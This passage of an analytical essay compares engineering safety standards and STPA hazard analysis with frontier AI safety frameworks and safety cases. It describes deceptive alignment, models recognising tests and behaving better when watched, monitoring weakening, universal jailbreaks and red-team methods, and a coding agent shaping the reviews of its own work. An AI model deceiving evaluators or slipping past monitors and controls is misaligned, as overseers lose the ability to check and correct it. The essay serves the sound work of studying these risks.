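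Both families also increasingly rely on argued safety cases. Feakins and colleagues find that much of their vocabulary already matches. What AI researchers call a threat model resembles a hazardous event, and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels resemble safety integrity levels. To show that the methods can be combined, Feakins and colleagues sketch a single safety argument covering two hazardous events for a frontier model: the model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims.

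They also argue that researchers' safety cases for frontier AI too often conclude that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test engines, but they base their safety argument mainly on decisions throughout the design that made failure less likely. This is a fair criticism of the research they review. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety documentation before a developer continues a training run would partly address it.

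### Is the disagreement only about a word?

Without using the word "safe", a standards engineer and a frontier evaluator could still agree that the truck will seriously injure someone about every 19 months and that the chat model would help a novice make a weapon. They would probably also agree that both systems need fixing. Their disagreement about these two systems is therefore mostly about the word, and the two families cover different parts of the work.

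The evaluator and the engineer disagree about what counts as evidence that the plant agent is safe, and about who may approve connecting it to the plant. New terminology would not settle either question. The evaluator might say that extensive tests found no sign of deception. The engineer could reply that an honest model can still open the wrong valve, and that none of those tests involved this reactor.

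Several authors have compared the two uses of "safety" and argued that the dispute is about more than words. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish a "Catastrophic Conception", which focuses on catastrophes from future systems, from an "Engineering Conception", which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They prefer a broader definition that includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, because the definition influences which research gets priority and which experts governments consult.

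The broader definition would include the truck, the chat model and the poisoned neighbour, as well as harms such as privacy violations that neither family covers much. It is a sensible way to define a research field but less useful for approving a product, because it doesn't specify how many people the truck may fail to detect or how good the chat model's filter has to be.

Khlaaf and Myers West think the confusion itself is dangerous. If a developer uses the term "safety case", a buyer may assume the system meets the limits the term implies in aviation or nuclear power. RobotCorp's attempt to reuse Google DeepMind's argument shows how this could happen. They are less convincing when they dismiss dangerous capabilities as speculative. They wrote in 2025, and by September 2026 OpenAI's Astra had broken through a browser's defences without help from the experts supervising it.

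### Compatible definitions, conflicting methods

IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from risk which is not tolerable. This definition could cover all three systems because it doesn't mention faults, machines or a maximum number of victims. Only the narrower term, functional safety, refers to equipment under control. Even a pandemic fits the definition of safety, since it injures many people's health. The definition fits less well for some outcomes that worry frontier developers, such as people losing control over AI systems without anyone being hurt, because IEC 61508 limits harm to injury and damage.

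Koopman and Widen argue that a standard should state explicitly what it covers rather than rely on a generous reading, because companies that want to comply cheaply will choose the narrowest interpretation of a definition. A carmaker could not honestly claim that a missed pedestrian is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, but the maker of the chat model could easily say that TR 5469 does not apply to the model.

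The methods also differ in what they measure. The truck's engineers multiply a failure rate by the number of times someone is in danger. The chat model's developer mostly tests what the model can do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that many frameworks don't explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world effects. If both teams wrote "low risk" about the plant agent, the engineer might mean one burst in 2,000 years, while the developer might mean that the model had shown no ability to carry out large-scale sabotage.

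The two families also conflict over updates. When somebody finds a new way around the chat model's filters, the developer should fix it within hours or days, whereas a functional safety engineer wants to keep a tested version unchanged. RobotCorp's safety case runs for three months, and if Google updates the model, the new version is not allowed to add code until RobotCorp has validated it. For the plant agent, a quick update could close a security hole but also invalidate the engineers' tests.

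The two families can also differ on what counts as a safe state. For the chat model's developer, it is usually a refusal. Suppose a toxic gas starts leaking at the plant and the agent has to work out how it will spread. A filter against chemical weapons could mistake this for a dangerous request and cut the agent off. The developer's safeguard would have worked as designed, but the operators would have lost their controller during an emergency. The plant's engineers would have to treat a refusal as a failure of the agent and make sure that the reactor can shut down without the agent.

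## Could the engineering standards take on catastrophic misuse and misalignment?

IEC 61508's definition of safety could cover even a pandemic, so engineers could bring catastrophic misuse under their standards without changing what "safe" means. It is less clear that they could analyse it with their existing methods.

### The case for extending the standards

The definition of risk sets no upper limit on severity, and designers already have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. TR 5469 can also apply beyond machinery. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition explains that the equipment under control can be a whole system as well as a single device, and that measures to reduce risk can be non-technical. An engineer could therefore treat a chat service as the equipment under control, and its misuse filter, customer identity checks and staff investigations of suspicious accounts as measures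 to reduce risk.

Engineers can also analyse hazards that don't involve a malfunction. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report from the viewpoint of system safety, the branch of engineering that manages hazards across technology, people and organisations together. Dobbe argues that AI researchers often confuse safety with reliability. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because pilots get updates and train for sudden changes. By the same reasoning, a chat model that gives correct instructions for making a weapon is a reliable component of an unsafe system.

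The best-known method for analysing such systems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which companies in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry use. The metal press can illustrate its four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as a crushed hand, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the ram moving while a hand is under it.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The light curtain's controller can stop the ram, and a supervisor can switch off the curtain to clear a jam.
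3. For each command, they look for ways it could be unsafe. The controller might not stop the ram, might stop it while it is pressing on a hand, might stop it too late, or might release it too soon.
4. They work out how each of these could happen. For example, the supervisor might leave the curtain off, believing that the next shift will switch it on.

Nothing in the last example is broken. STPA also defines a hazard differently from IEC 61508, as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Analysts therefore don't have to know how likely those conditions are, and the conditions can include someone trying to cause the loss.

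In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) write that losing control of AI can lead to losses as large as human extinction. They connect specific features of AI to the ways any control system can fail, and try the result on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They leave open whether their work would apply to AI far more capable than today's, and say it does not address alignment or help anyone decide whether to train or deploy a more capable model. Making that decision is much of what the frontier frameworks are for.

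### What STPA finds inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is an early attempt to apply the method to a frontier developer. It covers how a company oversees an AI agent that does research for the company but isn't fully trusted. Mylius found technical, human and organisational causes of possible losses. One, which no test of the model would reveal, is that security staff might lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research managers resist. Mylius argues that unstructured discussions among experts, which the companies' frameworks mention, may miss such causes, but doesn't claim that only STPA could find them.

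STPA need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented. The pilot was about keeping Google's services running, so it is evidence of how much work STPA takes but not of how well it would prevent catastrophes.

A year later, a broader study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), examined an AI agent that writes code inside a generic frontier company reconstructed from developers' public documents. In one analysis, Carlucci and colleagues compared those documents with what a complete control system would need, and listed about 50 points where something was missing, unclear or possibly inadequate. For example, they found no named role responsible for assessing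 catastrophic risk, for pausing or restricting the agent, or for keeping its access rules up to date. The documents also named nobody who could narrow a deployment, although somebody could authorise a wider one. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have filled these gaps internally.

In a separate analysis using STPA, they identified a stop command that comes too late as one of the unsafe commands. This can happen even when the alarm and the stop command work as designed and the person responds correctly. If an alarm takes 30 minutes to reach someone and the agent acts every ten seconds, the agent will take 180 actions before anyone can respond.

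Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which analysts use to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. They found that, over several months, staff might remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, grant more exceptions to the access rules, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision could be sensible, but together they would weaken every safeguard at once. A new model could also arrive overnight while the monitoring was still set up for the old one.

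These findings are plausible, but they are not evidence that any company has these problems. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, and they used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. Still, both studies show that engineers can apply STPA to frontier AI with little change to the method. The studies give more support for extending engineering methods to misalignment than to misuse, because they deal with a model inside a company that can monitor and stop it.

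### A model without a fixed use

Engineers normally start with a product's intended use when they list its hazards. A general-purpose model can do anything from writing a poem to debugging a power station's software. Khlaaf calls the risk assessment of such models "intractable" without a defined use, because they have too many applications and therefore too many risks. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general.

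Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from driverless cars, where it describes the conditions in which a car is designed to work. For AI, the description would cover the application, the people involved, the points of entry where something could go wrong, the groups who need protection and the assets at stake. Khlaaf lists 17 areas of application, eight kinds of people and six main points of entry. Assessors would therefore have 48 combinations to consider for a model with one application, before adding protected groups and assets. For a model used in all 17 areas they would have 816, and each area contains many different products.

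Assessors can identify much more specific hazards once they know the application. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a system checks photographs for skin cancer. The hazard is that the training data contain too few people with darker skin, the triggering event is that a doctor uses the system on such a patient, and the effect is a missed cancer.

This works well for a company that wants a model for one job, such as the operator of the chemical plant. It works less well for the developer of a general assistant. Even if the developer declared that the assistant was only for office work, a terrorist could still ask it about pathogens. To enforce the boundary, the developer would have to either block everything except office work, which would remove much of what customers pay for, or recognise dangerous requests, which requires the same misuse filter it would need without the boundary. If the developer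 publishes the model's weights, it can't enforce any boundary on people who run their own copy.

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analysis starts with the losses to be prevented, which helps because nobody can list everything people will do with a general assistant. There are far fewer ways for it to contribute to thousands of deaths. An engineer could take one of them, such as a novice obtaining working instructions for a pathogen, and trace it back through the filter, the account checks and the monitoring. Frontier developers already choose their capability thresholds in roughly this way. The lack of a fixed use is therefore a smaller obstacle for catastrophes than for everyday harms, although a new ability could still create a danger that nobody had listed.

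### Attackers who adapt

A failure rate is useful when the hazard doesn't adapt to the safeguard's weaknesses, as with the pressure in a reactor and the valve that relieves it. Attackers, however, search for weaknesses in a misuse filter. Suppose a filter misses one in 10,000 dangerous requests when testers choose them at random, but misses nearly all that use one particular trick. Once somebody publishes the trick, the average is a poor guide to how often the filter will fail in use.

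According to Mohseni and colleagues, engineering guidelines separate safety hazards from security hazards because an attacker exploits a system's weaknesses on purpose. The best response is to analyse the two together, as Khlaaf does by treating a threat as a type of hazard. Under this approach, known as security-informed safety, a safety assessment also covers deliberate attacks that could hurt people. Standards committees would have to drop TR 5469's exclusion of malevolent action, but they could build on the security standards, such as ISA/IEC 62443, that TR 5469 already cites for attacks on ordinary software.

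Engineers would also need a different measurement. Manufacturers have long rated safes by how many minutes an expert with tools needs to open them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, similarly measures how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, one that generally gets around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

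An engineer could ask a developer for evidence that it can detect and stop an attacker before the seven hours are up, just as a safe that resists for 30 minutes is good enough if the guards arrive within 20. This evidence would be more informative than a refusal rate, and analysts using STPA already look for safeguards that act too late.

The comparison applies only to the first success, because a burglar who opens one safe has to start again on the next, while a jailbreak that took seven hours to find may take a stranger seconds to copy. The institute could also bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. Seven hours of work is not much for a group planning mass murder, so the measurement can show which of two models is better protected, but not whether either is protected enough.

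A cautious engineer might therefore assume that a determined attacker will get past the filter, and so look for protection elsewhere. The plant's engineers can do this because the relief valve works whatever the AI agent does. Against a biological weapon, the next layer of protection might be a company that makes DNA to order and checks what its customers want it for. TR 5469 allows for such measures, but the AI developer does not control the DNA company, and a product standard has no obvious way to make anyone responsible for the whole chain.

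With misalignment, the possible attacker is part of the system. Carlucci and colleagues point out that FRAM is poorly suited to this because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. STPA can include a model that works against its overseers, as Mylius's study did. It can help analysts find ways such a model could cause a loss, but not estimate how likely the model is to try.

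### Catastrophes without precedent

Carlucci and colleagues count no catastrophic losses of control so far, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. Four years without such an event would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate higher than about one every 16 months. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one every 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years without one, and the models could not change during that time.

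Nuclear engineers estimated how likely a meltdown was even though they had few past meltdowns to count. They broke the accident into steps, such as a pump failing and its backup not starting, and used the failure rates of the parts. Carlucci and colleagues consider this approach promising for cyberattacks, where researchers have an established catalogue of the steps attackers take and decades of records. For loss of control, they found no agreed list of steps, and they consider tests of how models tend to behave too immature to estimate how likely each step is.

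Expert estimates could fill the gap, but their errors multiply when the estimates are combined. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and experts agree only that each has a probability between 1% and 10%. The probability of all four is then between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. An annual risk of one in 100 million might be tolerable even for a very large disaster, but one in 10,000 probably would not be.

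A standard could also stop asking for a rate and instead rely on strict working methods, as engineers already do for software. It could require the strictest methods for any model that might contribute to a catastrophe, however unlikely that seemed. Khlaaf explains that this would not be enough, because the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. A developer could therefore follow every prescribed method and still not know how the model will behave.

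The remaining option is expert judgement, which Mylius argues may be the most appropriate method when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. Khlaaf's risk table, which builds on an American military standard, lets assessors describe likelihood in words, from "frequent" to "improbable", but Khlaaf leaves open how they should choose among them for an AI system.

The table's highest severity category begins with a single death, even though the definition of risk has no upper limit. A model that might kill one patient therefore belongs in the same row as one that might help start a pandemic. ISO 26262's scale similarly ends with life-threatening or fatal injuries. A committee could easily add rows for thousands or millions of deaths. Giving assessors a reason to choose "improbable" over "remote" would be much harder, and that choice might decide whether they approve the model.

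STPA avoids the problem by not using probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards, because estimates from public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". A list of weaknesses is useful even without a ranking. But engineers can't use STPA to decide when they have fixed enough of them, because it doesn't estimate the risk and so can't show that the risk is tolerable.

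### Models that recognise tests

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution mainly during the test. Researchers helped expose this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. A language model might also behave better when it detects signs of a test, even if nobody programmed it to. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so such behaviour may become harder to catch.

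Engineers' statistical methods assume that test cases resemble real use. Suppose a model passes 600 tests, which would normally show a failure rate below 0.5%, but it identifies nine in ten of them as likely tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other 60 show how it behaves when it doesn't identify a test, and passing them shows only that its failure rate in that situation is below about 5%.

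That calculation is pessimistic, because a model's reasoning can include the possibility that it is in a test without its behaviour changing. The tests would also still be representative if that possibility came up just as much during ordinary work. The danger comes from a difference between tests and ordinary work, which a developer can't easily measure if it sees only good behaviour in tests.

Engineers would probably respond as the emissions researchers did, by collecting evidence from ordinary use. A developer can monitor a model in use and build tests from records of real tasks, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. This approach works well when failures are small enough to learn from, as when the imaginary shuttle company changes a route after one delayed ambulance, but not when the first failure might be catastrophic.

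Engineers could also make safety depend less on the model's behaviour. This is already the preferred approach in TR 5469, and it suits the plant agent, whose commands pass through a small piece of software with fixed limits. An agent that writes code throughout a company is harder to contain. Carlucci and colleagues describe how such an agent's work could gradually become part of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge its later work. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation before its code, and then check whether the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it independently. The limits on the agent would then no longer be fully independent of the model.

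### When engineers have no adequate method

Engineers could respond to all four obstacles by refusing to approve a frontier model until somebody can argue convincingly that its safeguards are good enough, just as a reactor should not start until somebody can make that argument for its relief valve. TR 5469 seems to offer a basis for this in Class III, because it gives no adequate methods for using AI in that class where it could affect a safety function.

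Class III describes a gap in engineers' knowledge, though. A language model that can only write limericks might belong in Class III because nobody can trace its behaviour to a specification, although it could hardly hurt anyone. TR 5469 is also only guidance, so it cannot forbid anything.

When someone has to approve a system before it runs, a lack of methods for showing that it is safe can still be enough to reject it. In a chemical plant, the people who want to install the model have to show that it is safe, so without such methods they can't use it for that purpose. Dobbe would support this outcome, since he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical settings should use simpler models or other solutions. This is good advice for a relief valve, because engineers can already control pressure without a language model.

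TR 5469 would do little about catastrophic misuse. A public chat model is the kind of system that worries frontier developers most, but it is not part of any safety function and does not affect one. If it has a place in TR 5469's table at all, it is at level D, the most permissive level, where developers may use AI of any class.

A new standard could correct this by treating the chat model as the equipment under control and its misuse filter as the safety function. The filter would be at level A1. But a filter that has to understand any request in any language will probably be a language model too, which would put it in Class III. Developers could not claim conformity for it, or for any general assistant that depended on it.

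Some people would welcome that result. A developer that can't show its safeguards work arguably shouldn't release a model that could help kill thousands of people. But the rule would also reject assistants that aren't capable enough to help anyone make a weapon, because their filters would be in Class III as well. To tell the two kinds of assistant apart, a standards committee would need to measure what each model can do, which is the purpose of a capability threshold. The committee could then require a convincing argument only for the dangerous ones.

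Even that rule might come too late for misalignment. Product standards mostly control what a company sells or installs, but the coding agent that Carlucci and colleagues studied is used only inside the company. A standard would have to cover internal use, and perhaps training, to stop such an agent from doing damage.

Someone must also have the power to enforce a refusal. Standards bodies can withhold a claim of conformity, but only a law, a regulator or a customer can keep a model off the market. Dobbe doubts that product safety standards will ever be sufficient for AI, partly because they concentrate on technical measures. Dobbe also cites research that found the technology industry heavily represented in the European bodies that write AI standards. Companies that helped write a standard might well resist a rule that their own products would fail.

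Carlucci and colleagues report that no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI exists yet. Even IEC 63187, a technology-neutral standard in development that takes a more modern approach to risk, is not expected to deal fully with the most advanced models, they report. A committee that wanted to cover these models could reuse the definition of risk and the methods of hazard analysis, but it would still have to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is tolerable and what to do with a model whose risk nobody can estimate.

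## Could the frontier frameworks take on the discipline of the engineering standards?

Frontier developers wrote their frameworks to address catastrophic misuse and misalignment, but they would have to add rigour to match the engineering standards. An engineer following those standards sets a tolerable level of risk, argues that the product meets it, and often has to convince somebody outside the company. Frontier developers could do the same, but setting the level depends on estimates that nobody can yet make well.

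### Putting a limit on risk

Frontier frameworks mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy, because risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, what resources they have and how well society is prepared. Suppose two models are equally good at guiding a novice towards a biological weapon, but only 200 vetted laboratories can use the first, while anybody can use the second. Both cross the same capability threshold, but the second is far more dangerous.

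A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear industry has two limits for the chance that a plant kills a member of the public. The risk is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million a year.

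Koessler and colleagues don't want developers to replace capability thresholds with numbers like these, because tests of capability are much more reliable than estimates of risk. They suggest using the numbers to decide where the capability thresholds should go:

1. Choose a limit on risk.
2. Model the steps by which a capability could lead to harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

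Staff would then test models against the resulting capability threshold, much as they do now. Koessler and colleagues think the limit should be only one of several considerations as long as the estimates remain poor.

One advantage is consistency, since a company that sets its biology and cybersecurity thresholds separately might accept 100 times more risk in one field than in the other without realising it. A limit chosen in advance is also harder to argue against when a model is ready for release. However, the company could still bias its risk estimate downwards to stay within the limit. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that different assessors estimate separate steps, so that no single person can skew the total. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, because the public bears the risk.

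### From a tolerable risk to a misuse filter

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a regulator allows a chat model to add at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Five novices a year make a serious attempt. With unrestricted help from the model each would have a 2% chance of success, and without it practically none. An unguarded model would therefore lead to 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 attacks a year, or one every ten years. The safeguards have to make up the difference:

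permitted failure rate = tolerable yearly probability / (attempts per year × chance of success with full help)

= 0.000001 / (5 × 0.02) = 0.00001

The safeguards may fail against at most one attacker in 100,000. A failure means that an attacker gets all the help they need despite the refusals, filters and account bans, which is much worse than getting one bad answer. For a conventional safety function, this rate would be at the strictest end of SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level. To demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 300,000 realistic attempts to get past the safeguards, all of them unsuccessful.

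The number of attempts is the hardest input to estimate. Developers can learn something about the chance of success by giving volunteers harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, but they have no similar test for how many people will try. There have been few past attacks, and the attackers didn't have the model. Access to it might tempt more people to try. Koessler and colleagues add that governments hold the intelligence about malicious groups while companies know what their models can do, so neither has all the information needed. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from one in 20 years to 50 a year, the permitted failure rate could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

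People also disagree about the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample limit of one in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample limit of 0.1% over the period of deployment for a catastrophe. If that period is a year, the safeguards in the example could fail against one attacker in 100 under the 0.1% limit, but only one in a million under the limit of one in 10 million.

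The calculation is still worth doing, because a developer can start from how often its safeguards fail and work out the risk it has accepted. If they fail against one attacker in 100, then on these assumptions the developer has accepted a 0.1% chance of a mass killing every year, which its leaders might not have agreed to if somebody had written it down.

### What a frontier safety case has to argue

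A framework is a policy for all of a company's models, whereas a safety case concerns one model in a particular setting and starts from the assumption that the model is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues explain that the safety case also has to justify the framework. The developer must show that the model scored below a capability threshold and argue that models below the threshold are safe enough to release.

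Clymer and colleagues divide the possible arguments into four types:

- **Inability:** The model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** The model could cause one, but filters, monitoring or other restrictions prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** The model could cause one despite the restrictions, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

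Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve. An engineer would find control familiar, because a misuse filter does the same job as a light curtain on a press. Trustworthiness is much harder to argue, because a model that was waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave would pass the same tests as a well-behaved one. They think ruling this out will probably take fundamental advances in research. They rated 16 specific arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful models, and none got the top rating on all three.

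Inability has received the most detailed treatment. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from GovAI and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, lays out an argument that a model can't do serious damage through cyberattacks. The developer describes ways an attack could happen, chooses tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and shows that the model fails at them. The template is a proof of concept and makes no claim about a particular model. Feakins and colleagues object that one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The gap matters because a model can fail every chosen task and still succeed at one that nobody thought of.

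Google DeepMind has adopted the engineers' definition of a safety case as well as the term. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the definition from a British defence standard and aims to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low".

### A worked example for misuse

The most complete published example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), is a control argument for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Researchers from the AI Security Institute co-wrote it.

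The developer hires a red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, and gives them a set of dangerous requests. It records how many requests each person gets the model to fulfil and how long this takes. Constant account bans would disrupt the test, so instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by finding out how hard it is to open a new account.

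The developer then estimates the risk:

yearly risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying, and the developer averages it over the time different attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If a novice would need 100 days to reach a 2% chance of success using the assistant without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards would take another 80 days, the novice needs 180 days to reach the same 2%. The risk falls because some attackers give up before then. The developer repeats the calculation for a world without the assistant and counts the difference as the risk the assistant adds.

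Treating safeguards as a delay solves a problem with the simple failure rate. If a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard gave attackers everything they needed at once, a limit of one failure in 100,000 would allow it to work for only about five minutes a year. But if attackers need months of help, the developer has time to respond. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after somebody released a universal jailbreak. The hypothetical developer in the simulation commits to fixing its safeguards or restricting access within one month of seeing the danger, so it has time to spare.

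This method works only if the developer notices the problem. The gap in Anthropic's misuse classifiers lasted eleven months before anybody found it, so a promise to respond within one month would not have helped. The method also suits slow attacks much better than fast ones. If a few answers from the model are enough to cause serious harm, the developer can't respond in time, and Clymer and colleagues do not resolve that case.

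Clymer and colleagues showed that a developer can connect hours of red-team work to a release decision. They did not show that any real assistant is safe, and they call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Much of the underlying evidence, including the number of attempts, is expert judgement. The argument also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so a developer would need a separate argument for well-funded groups.

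### Objections from safety engineers

Researchers at the University of York, who have worked on safety cases for decades, think AI researchers have borrowed too little of the practice. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case for the whole system around an AI model, including systems that use frontier models. Mylius proposes connecting the two fields by building the argument from the hazards found through STPA, which gives reviewers a better idea of what the developer looked for.

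Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues disagree, pointing out that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The recommendation still seems sensible for frontier AI. The developer writes the safety case and usually wants to release the model, so somebody should have the job of arguing that the system is dangerous. METR came close to doing this when it reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports.

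Multiplying probability by severity creates another difficulty. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk, and no developer could show that its model was safe enough. Feakins and colleagues suggest making risk as low as reasonably practicable, a principle that lets a developer stop when further safeguards would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the loss is infinite, so is the value of reducing its probability, and no cost is too high. The principle can help only if somebody first puts a finite value on the catastrophe or sets a probability below which it no longer counts. Many industries also apply the principle only to risks below an upper limit that nobody may exceed, and frontier developers have not set such a limit.

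There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but that critics think they can create false confidence because a good one is hard to write or review. In the nuclear and rail industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence. Much of the discipline may come from having to persuade that regulator.

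### How outsiders scored the frameworks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has assessed what the frameworks commit companies to do. In an evaluation first published in December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with quotations and reasons, and counted vague promises for less than firm ones. The final column below combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion:

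| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 | Best of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

None of the 12 companies scored above 10% for stating a tolerable risk as a combination of probability and severity, or for setting a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None had shown that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its own tolerance. All scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

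To score well on any of these criteria, a company has to make commitments that an outsider could show it had broken. Some of the reluctance to do so is understandable, since nobody knows how to measure the risk of a catastrophe reliably. That doesn't explain the zeros on interference, because a company needs no new science to promise that it won't suppress an unfavourable report. Companies can also copy existing governance practices. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on external audit for committing to one every year.

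Another weakness of the frameworks is their focus on familiar dangers. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. A hazard analysis under an engineering standard starts with that search.

Stelling and colleagues also compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration in AI research, while version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Google also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, which may have been harmless but made it harder to tell whether Google was keeping its promises.

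Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so the scores are weak evidence of how safe the companies' models are. Google may do more than it promises, while xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation that its framework had led people to expect. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall, although the scores come with detailed reasons that readers can check for favouritism. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, not the current one.

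### Harm below the bar

Even a framework that scored 100% could leave out most of the harm an engineer worries about. Suppose a patient asks a chat model how much of a heart drug to take, and the model answers with ten times the correct dose. Or suppose a model agrees with everything a distressed user says and makes the user's delusions worse. Feakins and colleagues mention psychological harm from this kind of flattery as something a focus on catastrophes can miss. Neither case involves a dangerous capability or comes close to thousands of deaths.

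The developers reply that other policies deal with such harms. Google describes its framework as a complement to its "existing suite of AI responsibility and safety practices", and Anthropic and OpenAI also handle less extreme harms elsewhere. A separate policy for catastrophes is reasonable, because catastrophes need different tests and the attention of senior staff, who might lose sight of them among thousands of complaints about wrong answers.

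But a separate policy may not impose the same discipline as an engineering standard. A usage policy mainly tells customers what they may not do, and the patient who asked about the dose broke no rule. An engineer would want to know how often the model is allowed to recommend a dangerous dose, who decided that this rate was tolerable, and how anyone would notice if it rose. If a hospital bought the model to advise on doses, its engineers could ask those questions about that use, but nobody has that job when a patient uses a general assistant at home.

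### What the law adds

California's SB 53 has made part of this voluntary practice mandatory. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and its effective date is 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for covered developers: publish a framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents.

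California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control. If a model attacked a hospital network on its own and 60 patients died, the harm would be far below OpenAI's threshold but above California's. Ten thousand separate overdoses would not meet California's definition, because they would not be a single incident.

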